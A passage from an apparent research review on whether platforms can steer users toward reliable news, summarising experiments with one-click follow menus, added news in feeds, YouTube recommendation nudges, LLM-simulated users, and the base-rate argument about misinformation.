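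An intermediate source might even make the next step harder. *The consequences of online partisan media* describes an experiment during the 2018 US midterm campaign that made people's online news more partisan, steering one group toward Fox News. The paper reports that the change in what they read lasted at least eight weeks, and that their trust in the mainstream media was still lower up to a year later. On User A's path, the step from Freedom Bunker to Fox News is smaller than the step to Politico. If Fox News lowers User A's trust in mainstream outlets, the step to Politico will then be harder than it was at the start. The participants were not readers of conspiracy sites, however, and Fox News might have the opposite effect on such a reader.

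A recommender could instead make the first step small by choosing the right kind of story. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, argue that people dislike the other side's outlets partly because of inaccurate stereotypes about outlets they rarely read. In three survey experiments, nonpolitical or politically neutral stories from those outlets reduced the hostility. So a platform could introduce an Infowars reader to a top-rated newspaper through its weather or sports coverage, without recommending any mediocre outlet in between.

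### Do unwelcome recommendations drive people away?

Social judgment theory predicts that a message deep within the range of positions a reader rejects can push the reader further from it. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2023), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, created these conditions by paying liberals to read political articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives to read extreme outlets on the left. Surveys and browsing records showed few signs that participants hardened their views or came to dislike the other side more. A reliable newspaper should provoke less of a reaction than these extreme outlets. But the study measured political attitudes, and a reader could keep the same attitudes while losing patience with whoever recommended the articles.

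There is less evidence on people who leave. In Levy's experiment, participants offered outlets with opposing views subscribed to an average of 1.51 of them, and two weeks later they still followed about 1.42 more such outlets than the control group. Few had unsubscribed, but Levy did not repeat the offer to those who declined it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, in which a browser extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months, it showed one group of 1,444 users added news from 95 credible sources, on topics that matched their interests. These users were no more likely to drop out than those in the other groups. However, the analysis covers only the 9,386 people, out of 17,095 who installed the extension, who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, so it leaves out anyone who disliked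 the new articles enough to remove the extension within days.

A quitting probability of 0.2 per refusal therefore looks too high for ordinary users. Readers can also learn to scroll past recommendations without leaving the platform, which makes the recommendations as ineffective as if the readers had quit. None of these studies measured whether each refusal made the next one more likely.

### Committed conspiracy readers

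Defenders of small steps can reply that none of these participants were the readers Trust Nudging is meant for. Fewer than 4 percent of the people who saw Levy's ads completed the survey. Casas and colleagues paid people to read, so their study cannot show who would have chosen the articles on their own. Many of Chen and Yang's students were already skeptical of official information, since about 69 percent said before the experiment that they did not completely trust China's central government.

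The reply is less convincing for the Fox News viewers. They watched about 14 hours of the channel a week and 92 percent identified as Republican, according to CJR (2022), so they were committed partisans by ordinary standards. But Broockman and Kalla excluded everyone who refused to watch CNN for money, and those people are the most likely to refuse a gold-standard recommendation. The payment also bypassed the voluntary choice that a recommender depends on. The experiment shows what happens after someone has accepted a distant source, but it gives little evidence of how many people would accept one without being paid.

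The closest evidence on resistant readers comes from Kurek and colleagues. Their ads for accurate health sources drew few clicks from X users who followed health misinformation. Small steps could help most when acceptance is this low, but only if such readers accept a nearby source much more often than a distant one, and we don't yet know whether they do.

An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning regular readers of sites such as Infowars to be offered either slightly better sources or the best ones. The researchers would have to find these readers through browsing or follower data, because volunteers are probably more open to new sources. They would make the same number of offers to both groups, pay nobody for accepting, and record every acceptance, refusal and departure from the first day. A third group could receive no offers, and a fourth could receive nonpolitical stories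 from top-rated outlets.

The researchers should compare how many people in each group regularly read a reliable source after six months or a year, counting everyone who left as a failure. If the true figures were 2 percent for gold-standard offers and 4 percent for small steps, they would need about 1,140 people in each of those two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Levy's experiment was many times larger, but finding enough committed conspiracy readers and keeping track of those who leave would be much harder.

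## Do readers take up better news when it is offered?

Researchers have offered better news to thousands of users of Facebook, X, Reddit and YouTube. Many took it when it required only one click or appeared among their recommendations. Ratings and messages that left the next step to the reader had much less effect. These users were more typical than committed conspiracy readers. Nobody seems to have tested whether small or large steps toward better news work better for that group.

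### A one-click menu of news pages

People might follow poor sources on Facebook because they don't know which sources are reliable, or because they never get around to choosing. Braghieri and colleagues designed their experiment to tell these explanations apart. In early 2025 they split 2,182 people who already followed at least one news page randomly into six groups.

Participants in three of the groups saw a menu of 12 news pages they did not follow and up to 12 that they did. They could follow or unfollow each page on Facebook itself with one click. The new outlets covered the political spectrum, and the researchers left out any with low reliability. They did not pay or encourage anyone to make changes. One of these groups saw only the menu, another also saw each outlet's NewsGuard score, and the third also saw each outlet's political leaning. Another group received the same NewsGuard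 scores without a menu.

Of the people who saw the menu alone, 71 percent followed or unfollowed at least one page. By the end of the experiment, they had added an average of 1.90 pages, compared with 0.09 for people who received only the scores.

| What participants saw | Change in average reliability (0 to 100), right after | Four weeks later | Change in political slant (0 to 1), right after |
|---|---|---|---|
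| Menu alone | +0.5 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.06 |
| Menu with political leanings | +0.1 (not significant) | 0.0 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Menu with NewsGuard scores | +2.5 | +2.3 | −0.07 |
| NewsGuard scores without a menu | −0.1 (not significant) | 0.0 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

The slant in the last column is how far the average of a person's pages lies from the political center. It was 0.45 in the control group. The menu lowered slant mainly because people added outlets from the other political side.

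The menu alone made people's news more balanced but not more reliable, probably because people are better at judging an outlet's politics than its quality. The correlation between the perceived and actual partisanship of their pages was 0.61, but for reliability it was only 0.19. Almost a third of those with low-reliability pages thought their pages were highly reliable. Democrats tended to rate an outlet as less reliable the further right they placed it, and Republicans did the reverse. People picked more reliable outlets when NewsGuard scores appeared next to the buttons.

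The scores were evidently useful to people, yet those who received them without a menu hardly used them, even though Braghieri and colleagues estimate that following a page on Facebook takes only about three seconds. The researchers conclude that people rarely reconsider what they follow unless something prompts them to. Only 28 percent said they typically followed a news page because they had looked for it. The rest had seen someone share a post from it or had accepted a suggestion from Facebook.

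Leaving bad outlets off the menu apparently would not by itself have improved people's reading. When the researchers simulated random clicks on the same menu, average reliability fell slightly, presumably because many participants already followed better pages than the typical one on offer.

Participants had little room to gain more than 2.5 points, since their pages averaged 86 out of 100 at the start. If someone follows six pages that average 86 and adds two that score 96, the average rises to 88.5. If the six pages had averaged 50, adding the same two would have raised the average by 11.5 points. The experiment does not show whether people with such poor sources would choose as well. The researchers broke the effect down by age, gender, education, party and use of Facebook for news, but not by how reliable a person's news had been.

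Only 20 percent of participants unfollowed any pages, so a reader of a conspiracy site who adds a newspaper will usually go on seeing the conspiracy site. Leaving the old pages in place fits the definition of a nudge, but a higher average then does not necessarily reflect less exposure to bad sources.

### From following to reading

Four weeks later the researchers showed people the menu again, and by the end people had dropped only 5 percent of the pages they had added. This makes it unlikely that they had clicked out of curiosity.

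Some participants might have been trying to please the researchers. To test this, Braghieri and colleagues gave 310 people the menu with scores, but told them the team would no longer see which pages they followed, and gave up its access. A month later the team asked for access again, and 99 percent of those who took the final survey agreed. Reliability had risen by 1.8 points in this group, compared with 2.3 points in the group the researchers could observe, and the difference was not statistically significant.

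Following a page also led some people to read the outlet. Some participants let the researchers track their browsing on a computer. Over the next month, those in the control group had a 9 percent chance of visiting the website of any given outlet that the menu would have listed. Seeing the menu raised this chance by 2 percentage points. Since people followed only about a fifth of the listed outlets, the researchers estimate that following one raised the chance of a visit by 10.5 points, more than doubling it.

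There is less evidence that people read more news from reliable sources overall. In the control group, 74 percent visited at least one website with a NewsGuard score above 80. The share was about 6 points higher among those who saw a menu, but this difference could be due to chance, as could the difference in the number of such visits. With browsing data from only 538 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. Or people may have visited the new outlets instead of other reliable ones.

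Four weeks after seeing a menu, participants trusted the news in their Facebook feed about 0.13 SD more than the control group did. They were also about 0.11 SD more satisfied with it, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.064).

### News posts added to the feed

A platform could put better news directly into people's feeds instead of offering it in a menu. Stray and colleagues did this in one arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for new ways to rank social media posts. Technical problems delayed the arm's start until October 2024, so its 1,444 users saw the added news for about four months around the US election instead of the experiment's full six months.

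The system collected recent posts from 95 outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, another rating company, considered highly reliable. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. To personalize the selection, the system sampled 50 posts that the platform had recently served to a user and looked for the news posts most similar to each. It queued those that came up most often and added them to the feed, up to 15 percent of the user's daily posts, without deleting anything.

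Hostility between the parties fell by 0.044 standard deviations in this group, on an index that combines how warmly people feel toward each party's voters and how comfortable they would be with friends from each party. Knowledge of recent news did not measurably change.

However, users reported a worse experience, by 0.068 SD. This index is based on whether people have recently learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with others, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they consider bad for the world. The change is small, but it contrasts with the satisfaction of the people who used the menu. People may mind news less when they have chosen the outlet, but the two studies used different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

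Stray and colleagues also tested four other ways of changing the feed:

| What the browser extension did | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Raised "bridging" posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
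| Swapped political posts for ones that both parties should find valuable | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Swapped political posts for ones that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |

An asterisk marks results that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time if the change had no effect.

The researchers don't know why adding news made the experience worse. They suggest that negative news can put people in a bad mood, and that users may miss posts from accounts they follow when other content replaces them. The second explanation fits the added-news arm poorly, since the system only pushed the other posts further down. Replacing posts with ones that both parties should find valuable also brought in accounts that users did not follow, but it had no measurable effect on their experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, *It's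 Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that they had little opportunity to test the designs on users beforehand. A version revised after user testing might do better.

It is also unclear how many people read the added posts. The number of likes, shares and similar actions did not measurably change on any of the three sites. The fall in polarization suggests that users noticed at least some of the news, but the experiment is better evidence about exposure to news than about willingness to read it.

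### Raising good posts and lowering bad ones

Two of the other arms are relevant to whether promotion works better with or without demotion. In one, the extension moved up "bridging" posts and comments, those that software judged to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. In the other, it also moved down posts and comments with insults, moral outrage and similar features. Neither arm added or removed any posts or comments, and the average post moved by about 30 percent of the length of the list.

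Of the two arms, only the combination measurably reduced polarization. It also increased people's trust in others by about 0.10 SD. But the difference between the two arms could be due to chance, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't show that promotion needs demotion to work. The added-news arm reduced polarization about as much as the combination did, without targeting bad posts.

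The combination didn't seem to have more drawbacks than promotion alone. Users didn't report a worse experience, and they spent more time on X than the control group. The software rated how people wrote, not whether they were right, so it could have moved a politely worded hoax up. The result therefore applies more to hostile posts than to false ones.

### News among YouTube's recommendations

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed what YouTube's own algorithm recommends. They set out to correct two tendencies of such algorithms: leading many people to watch mostly entertainment and little news, and steering strong partisans toward content they agree with.

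YouTube's algorithm learns from what an account watches. A browser extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in the background, so the algorithm responded as if the user had become interested in them. Yu and colleagues first tried this on 8,600 automated accounts and then ran a month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent YouTube users.

People in the treated group watched 1.01 more news videos per active day than people in the control group, and the share of news in their viewing was 16.3 percentage points higher. The experiment also tested nudging users, rather than the algorithm, toward news, but this had no observable effect on what they watched.

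The YouTube results are the best evidence that people will take up news they have not asked for. Unlike someone scrolling through a feed, a person on YouTube eventually has to choose a video, and most of the options in view are recommendations. That may be why added news changed behavior more clearly on YouTube than in the feeds that Stray and colleagues altered. The experiments also measured different things, so the comparison is rough.

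### A simulation of the same idea

A platform would want to know where to put the news and how much to show, but testing every option on people is expensive. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used 13,835 simulated users instead. Each user was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with an assigned name, age, gender and level of education. In each of 20 rounds, every user saw a feed of 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow.

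| Change to the feed | Actions on news per round | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts at random places | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Two news posts that appear to come from celebrities | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts at random places | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts at or near the top | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues checked whether their simulated users behave like people by comparing them with the YouTube experiment, which shares two authors with the simulation. In that experiment, news rose by 12.0 percentage points as a share of people's recommendations and by 16.3 points as a share of their viewing, a ratio of 1.36 extra points watched for each extra point recommended. The corresponding ratio in the simulation was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

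The simulated and real users' responses were less alike than 1.33 and 1.36 suggest. Adding two posts raised the share of news in the simulated feed by 4.9 points, while adding four raised it by 9.9, much closer to the 12.0 points on YouTube. The four-post comparison is therefore fairer, and in it the simulated users responded less than the real ones. The simulation also counted likes and similar actions, while the YouTube study counted videos watched.

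The figure for news at the top needs even more caution. In the unaltered feeds, 70 percent of all actions went to the first three posts, and a post in first place got the same response whether or not it was news. A language model receives the entire feed as one long text instead of scrolling through it as a person does, and a post's position in that text affects how much the model responds to it. Li and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the size of the effect found for putting news at the top.

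The direction is more credible, because position also affects what people choose to read. *Nudges for news recommenders* (2025) describes a field experiment in which placing articles about the environment more prominently made people more likely to select them, engage with them and remember them. Simplifying the text did not have these effects, and neither change lowered users' satisfaction. A platform that wants people to read better news might therefore do more by moving a few articles up than by adding many further down.

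### Replies from bots and ratings in the browser

Other attempts had weaker results. In *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) studied 28,457 Twitter users for two weeks. When someone tweeted about sports, entertainment or lifestyle, a bot replied with a remark that fitted the tweet, a link to a relevant section of a high-quality news site and a suggestion to follow the outlet.

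The users who received these replies followed somewhat more news accounts, but the replies did not lead them to post more about politics or like more political content. Most of the effects were small and limited to people who already tweeted about politics. The bots thus had the least influence on people with little interest in news, whom the researchers had hoped to reach through their other interests.

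In *News credibility labels have limited average effects*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) asked a random group of Americans to install a browser extension that showed NewsGuard's ratings next to links in search results and social media feeds. After three weeks, they could not detect any average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. The labels identify bad sources but don't offer better ones, so they are not a nudge in the narrower sense used here.

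The people who read the most misinformation seemed to improve their news diet substantially. Aslett and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from a small part of the sample. The finding would be important if it held up, because Horne and colleagues expect warnings not to work on these readers.

### What made an offer work

The NewsGuard scores provide the cleanest comparison. Aslett and colleagues showed them in the browser and Braghieri and colleagues showed them in a survey, and neither changed what people read or followed. The same scores did change what people followed when they appeared next to a "follow" button. People seem to need to be able to act on an offer immediately, while they are already making a decision. Levy's one-click subscriptions also allowed this. The bot, by contrast, interrupted people who were talking about football, and they had to leave the conversation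 to take up its offer.

It also helps if the reader has to decide only once. A person who follows a page will receive its posts for months without thinking about it again. Braghieri and colleagues call this a soft commitment, because a choice made in a thoughtful moment shapes later reading. A browser label, by contrast, requires the reader to notice it and resist a tempting link every time. The YouTube method needs no decisions once someone has installed the extension, and its effect can last because the algorithm keeps using what it has learned about the account.

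A drawback of relying on an easy choice is that whoever draws up the menu has a great deal of influence. People chose sensibly from it but rarely looked beyond it. In the four weeks after they saw the menu alone, only 6.3 percent of participants added a news page that had not been on it.

Making an offer easy to take up or permanent doesn't help if it reaches only people who don't need it. The participants in the Facebook experiment already followed fairly reliable pages, and 62 percent had a college degree. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people to find enough who would install their extension and keep it. The bots could approach people who had not volunteered, as could the ads for health sources that Kurek and colleagues showed to followers of misinformation, but both had little success. This may be partly because they reached less willing people and partly because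 a reply or an ad is easier to ignore than a menu. The existing experiments can't separate these reasons because nobody has shown the menu to people who had not volunteered.

A platform could easily offer its users better news. Facebook already interrupts them to suggest a review of their privacy settings, and Braghieri and colleagues propose a similar prompt for news pages. Some people would close the prompt, but it would at least reach those who never sign up for studies.

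### Would a platform do it?

Platforms may have a financial reason not to promote better news, since they earn money from advertising, which depends on how much people use them. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news across seven social media platforms* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) examined more than 10 million posts linking to news, shared in January 2024 on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. On all seven, posts that linked to lower-quality news drew more engagement on average.

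The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared posts by the same user, so popular accounts sharing worse news doesn't fully explain it. It held even without a ranking algorithm, which suggests that users' preferences are at least partly responsible. An algorithm that ranks posts by predicted engagement would tend to rank worse sources higher, even if nobody at the company intended it.

The commercial cost of better news may still be modest. High-quality news was much more common on these platforms and received far more engagement in total. Untrustworthy sources also make up a small part of most people's feeds. Suppose, for illustration, that a post from such a source draws 10 percent more engagement than a better one. These sources supplied 1.1 percent of the content seen by the median Facebook user in 2020, so replacing every such post would reduce that user's engagement by about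 0.1 percent. Even for someone with a share of 14 percent, the reduction would be about 1.4 percent.

News that a platform adds to a feed mostly competes with posts from friends and with entertainment, which may hold people's attention better. The experiment by Stray and colleagues gives the most direct estimate of how adding news affects the time people spend on a platform. It reduced time on Facebook by 0.38 minutes a day, or about 7 percent of the time these users spent there on their computers. Time on X rose by about 6 percent, though this could be chance. A combined measure for all three sites did not change measurably. The combined result may be reassuring for society, but Meta would look at the figure for Facebook and find a 7 percent loss hard to accept. The same change might suit X. The researchers could not alter feeds on phones, where people use social media most, so the real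 effect could be larger or smaller.

The YouTube experiment was more favorable, since Yu and colleagues found no harm to users' engagement with the site. A menu also doesn't have to take up space in the feed. If a menu makes users slightly more satisfied with the news they see, as it may have done on Facebook, a company could have its own reason to offer one.

Platforms have nevertheless been moving away from news. Nieman Lab cites algorithm changes at Facebook and Instagram and Elon Musk's hostility toward the news media at Twitter, and says YouTube draws its users toward entertainment. Meta partly reversed its policy in January 2025, announcing that it would again recommend more political content to people who want it, but the change applies to political content in general and doesn't favor reliable sources.

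These decisions also limit what a nudge can achieve. Following a newspaper's page has little effect if the platform ranks its posts too low for anyone to see. The menu worked partly because Facebook showed people posts from the pages they had added, and participants reported seeing more of these posts. A company that made all news less visible would weaken the effect of every such choice, including those its users have already made.

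Braghieri and colleagues suggest that charities could offer the menu if platforms refuse, or that regulators could promote it. But a charity would still need Facebook's cooperation, because the one-click buttons depended on a technical connection that Facebook controls. Browser extensions don't need that cooperation, but people have to install them.

Some of the team behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building recommendation software for Bluesky, a social network that lets its users choose among feeds made by outsiders. Their project, GreenEarth, is open source and will let people use or design such feeds. The team won't need a company to give up engagement, but they will have to persuade each reader to switch feeds.

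## Do readers learn more from added good news than from removed bad news?

Whether adding good news helps people more than removing false news depends partly on how much false news they see. If nearly everything they read is true, removing the false stories can't help much, but getting them to believe slightly more of the true ones might. Adding good news may not achieve this, because people can follow a good newspaper without learning anything from it.

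### The base-rate argument

In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) turned this idea into a simple model. They simulated 1,000 people who come across news items, 5 percent of which are misinformation. They based that share on studies of online news in the United States and Europe, most of which count as misinformation everything from sources known for false, low-quality or hyperpartisan stories. The estimates range from 0.1 percent of people's online news in the UK to 6 percent in the highest American study.

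On average, the simulated people accept 60 percent of the reliable items and 30 percent of the misinformation, roughly as participants do in experiments with true and fake headlines. The model's "global information score" is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of false ones accepted, as a percentage of all items:

score = 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30 = 55.5

If everyone rejected all misinformation, the score would rise by only 1.5, to 57. Each extra percentage point of belief in reliable news raises it by 0.95.

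Acerbi and colleagues report that, in their simulations, raising belief in reliable news by one point does as much good as eliminating belief in misinformation. The averages alone give a figure of about 1.6 points, and the difference may be due to chance variation between the simulated people. Even if people believed 90 percent of the misinformation they saw, raising belief in reliable news by only four or five points would do as much good as eliminating belief in misinformation.

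The researchers also tried versions less favorable to their argument. In one, accepting misinformation made people reject reliable news more often. In another, accepting misinformation increased its supply, as a recommendation algorithm might. Misinformation became common relative to reliable news only when accepting misinformation affected supply about a hundred times as strongly as accepting reliable news did.

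However, the model doesn't account for how hard each improvement is to achieve. Raising belief from 60 to 61 percent may be harder than it sounds, because it has to happen across everything people read. Acerbi and colleagues also want platforms to keep fighting misinformation, since those efforts may be why it is rare. They argue that additional effort should go mainly into increasing trust in reliable news. They note that misinformation may be more common in poorer countries, and that the estimates leave out group chats, memes and people's own posts.

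### How the answer changes for heavy consumers

The example below applies the same reasoning to two Facebook users who each see 1,000 items. The shares of false items come from the 2020 election study, with the simplification that everything from an untrustworthy source is false. The rates of belief are assumptions.

| | Median user | Heavy consumer |
|---|---|---|
| False items | 11 | 140 |
| Share of false items believed | 30% | 50% |
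| False beliefs prevented by removing 70% of false items | 2.3 | 49 |
| True beliefs added by one point more belief in true items | 9.9 | 8.6 |

For the median user, removal takes away 7.7 false items, 2.3 of which the user would have believed. A one-percentage-point rise in belief across 989 true items adds 9.9 true beliefs, over four times as many. For the heavy consumer, removal has the larger effect, and belief in true news would have to rise by 5.7 points to add as many true beliefs as removal prevents false ones.

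These comparisons treat a false belief as being as harmful as a missing true one. If a false belief is more than 4.3 times as harmful, removal is better even for the median user. For the heavy consumer, removal is better if a false belief is at least about 18 percent as harmful as a missing true one. A person who wrongly believes that a vaccine is deadly may refuse it, while someone who can't name a government minister has usually lost little.

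Acerbi and colleagues reply that each piece of misinformation could be countered by a piece of reliable information, so if a false belief is very harmful, the true belief that corrects it is very valuable. But this argument applies only to true news that refutes a harmful falsehood, and most true news doesn't. Acerbi and colleagues also cite evidence that much misinformation has minimal effects. Researchers still disagree about this. Mercier discussed it with Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge social psychologist who takes a different view, in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024).

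The illustration is also weak because the Facebook proportions cover all kinds of posts, including family photos that contain no news. If fewer than about 230 of the median user's other 989 posts are news, the one-point gain adds fewer than 2.3 true beliefs, and removing misinformation helps more. The base-rate argument is therefore stronger for all the news a person reads than for a social media feed.

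If news is scarce in a feed, though, a platform can add more of it. A reader who read and believed 60 percent of 20 additional news posts would gain 12 true beliefs.

Some true stories also mislead, as the Chicago Tribune's vaccine story did, but the model counts them as reliable if their source is reliable. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods*, describes research showing that social media users who often share fake news also share selected factual articles from reputable outlets to support false claims. Adding reliable news to a feed could give these users more articles to use this way.

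### Two news accounts for two weeks

The best direct evidence on what people learn from added news comes from a two-week experiment in France and Germany. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, recruited Instagram and WhatsApp users through a market research company in March 2024. Of these, 3,395 completed surveys before and after the experiment.

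The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to follow two news accounts and turn on notifications. The French participants followed France Info, a public news service, and Hugo Décrypte, the country's most popular news influencer. The Germans followed two newspapers, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The control group followed two accounts on subjects such as cooking, cinema or art.

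Both surveys included a quiz on current affairs, with questions such as the date of the next European election and the southernmost town in the Gaza Strip. Participants also said whether they had heard of several true and false news stories and how accurate they thought each was. The second survey added questions about events from the two weeks between the surveys.

| Outcome | Effect of following the news accounts (standardized) |
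|---|---|
| Trust in the news | +0.13 |
| Awareness of true stories | +0.08 |
| Current affairs knowledge | +0.07 |
| Telling true stories from false ones | +0.06 |
| Awareness of false stories | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Feeling informed | +0.01 (not significant) |

These effects are small. The gain in knowledge was about one more correct answer for every eight people. But participants followed only two new accounts among what may have been hundreds, and they did not have to read the posts. Among those who followed all the instructions, the effects on knowledge, awareness of true stories and the ability to tell true stories from false ones were nearly twice as large. Interest in politics and feelings about parties and countries did not measurably change.

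People in the experiment got better at telling true stories from false ones because they believed more of the true stories. Their belief in false stories did not change, although UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* mentions the possibility that factual news makes users "more resilient to misinformation".

It was also a weak test of that possibility. The researchers found no new false stories circulating during the two weeks, so all the false stories in the second survey were about earlier events or repeated from the first survey. Five of the seven true stories were about events during the experiment. Participants could learn about those events from the accounts they followed, but they probably saw few corrections of the older falsehoods.

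Altay and colleagues suggest that exposing people to reliable news could be more effective than reducing their exposure to poor sources. Their experiment is consistent with this, but it did not test the effect of removing poor sources.

The participants also belonged to a paid survey panel and had to upload screenshots to prove they had followed the accounts. Nearly 88 percent followed both, but their compliance with the study doesn't show that they would accept such a recommendation from a platform. About half said they were unlikely to unfollow the accounts afterward, and some commented that they hadn't known they could follow news organizations on these apps.

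Notifications may have been essential. Only 48 percent of participants proved they had turned them on for both accounts, and there were no significant effects among those who followed the news accounts without notifications. Participants chose whether to turn them on, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a notification shows a headline to someone who might never scroll to it in a feed. This could help explain why the added news in the experiment by Stray and colleagues did not measurably improve knowledge.

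The results may not hold in other settings. France and Germany have strong public broadcasters, and the experiment took place during two wars and shortly before a European election, when there was a lot of news to learn. On TikTok, where most people watch recommended videos, users might never see posts from a news account they follow. *News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (2025) replicates earlier survey research linking news use to less belief in false news. It doesn't add much independent support, because it also covers 3,395 people in France and Germany and probably uses the same surveys.

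### True news can make a prompt work better

Another experiment suggests that good news can help people act on a measure against bad news. *Fighting misinformation with truth*, a June 2026 column published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, describes a test with 10,000 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The test compared fact-checks with a prompt to "think carefully before retweeting", as quoted by Nonrival (2026), a newsletter that summarizes policy research. The prompt reduced the sharing of false news more than the fact-checks did.

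This is surprising, because users rated true and false stories as almost equally credible. They could easily recognize a story's partisan bias but often couldn't tell whether it was true. The column reports that the measures worked substantially better when users also saw "uncontroversial" true news, which they could reliably distinguish from false stories.

For example, suppose someone is choosing between two political stories and gives each a 50 percent chance of being true. A reminder to think about accuracy gives them no reason to prefer either story, though they may decide to share neither. If the feed also contains a story they consider 90 percent likely to be true, the reminder could lead them to share that one instead. Nonrival offers a related explanation, that people use mainstream news as an anchor when judging what is true.

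If the finding holds more widely, adding good news and discouraging the spread of bad news are partly complements, and a platform that shows less of all kinds of news could make its own prompts less effective. The choice of true stories also matters, because readers may find a well-sourced report on a disputed political claim as hard to judge as a hoax. However, the experiment concerned what people share, and people may share better stories without learning more from them.

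An earlier experiment also found that a measure aimed at false news can increase the sharing of true news. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) tested several measures on Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, including fact-checks, an extra click to confirm a share, and a prompt to consider the content carefully. Making people aware of misinformation was the most effective measure, reducing the sharing of false news and increasing the sharing of true news. The final version appeared in Econometrica in September 2026, according to the RePEc page *Théo Marquis*.

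### Warnings can also lower belief in true news

The general warning about misinformation that Clayton and colleagues tested made people doubt true news. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, studied this side effect with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, which contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, depending on their group. Each type had two versions. For example, one fact-check emphasized who had made a claim, while the other emphasized the claim itself. A control group saw none of these posts. Everyone then rated three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

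In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, but four also lowered belief in the true ones. In Poland, only the two fact-checks lowered belief in the false statements, while four versions lowered belief in the true ones. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong, possibly because the participants were younger. Only the fact-checks in the United States made people better at telling true statements from false ones. In Poland, news coverage that did not mention the rarity of misinformation made people worse at this.

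The American fact-check that emphasized the source lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. If people saw equal numbers of both, it would reduce false beliefs more than true ones. But if it changed belief in all news by the same amounts, and 5 percent of that news were false, belief in false news would fall by 0.018 points averaged over all items, and belief in true news by 0.101, more than five times as much. The two drops would be equal only if about 23 percent of the news were false.

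But this calculation extrapolates far from the result of a short survey experiment. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, both the benefits and the side effects had disappeared. The side effect also doesn't always occur. The American fact-check that emphasized the claim reduced false beliefs by 0.37 points without significantly affecting belief in true statements. In Poland, though, that version had the side effect and the version emphasizing the source did not.

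An experiment's design might also produce skepticism that wouldn't occur elsewhere. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, raises this possibility for studies that show people more false items than true ones. That can't be the whole explanation here, because Hoes and colleagues used more true statements than false ones. In an *Author Correction*, they later declared as a competing interest funding from Facebook's parent company, which they had previously mentioned only in the acknowledgments.

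### Most tests contain too much false news

In many experiments on accuracy prompts, people see equal numbers of true and false headlines. A prompt might work in those experiments because false headlines appear so often, but fail in a real feed, where hundreds of posts may separate one false headline from the next. Butler, Prike and Ecker tested this with 1,387 Americans in a simulated feed (*Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence*, 2024).

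The nudge consisted of a reminder to consider accuracy, a statement that most Americans think it is very important to share only accurate content, and a request to rate one headline. People then scrolled through a feed in which 50, 20 or 12.5 percent of posts were false headlines. The 12.5 percent feed also contained 30 social posts, such as holiday updates.

Across the three feeds, the nudge reduced the odds that people would share a false headline by about 30 percent and did not measurably change their sharing of true ones. Butler and colleagues had expected it to work best in the feed with the most false headlines, but found no significant difference between the feeds. Within individual feeds, the improvement was clear in the two with less misinformation but fell just short of statistical significance in the one with the most. Perhaps seeing so many false headlines had already made people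 think about accuracy.

This is reassuring about accuracy prompts, but even 12.5 percent is more than eleven times the share of untrustworthy content that the median Facebook user saw in 2020. People also saw the posts right after the nudge, and its effect seemed to shrink as they scrolled through the two feeds with less misinformation, though not significantly. The nudge did not make people significantly better at choosing which headlines to like.

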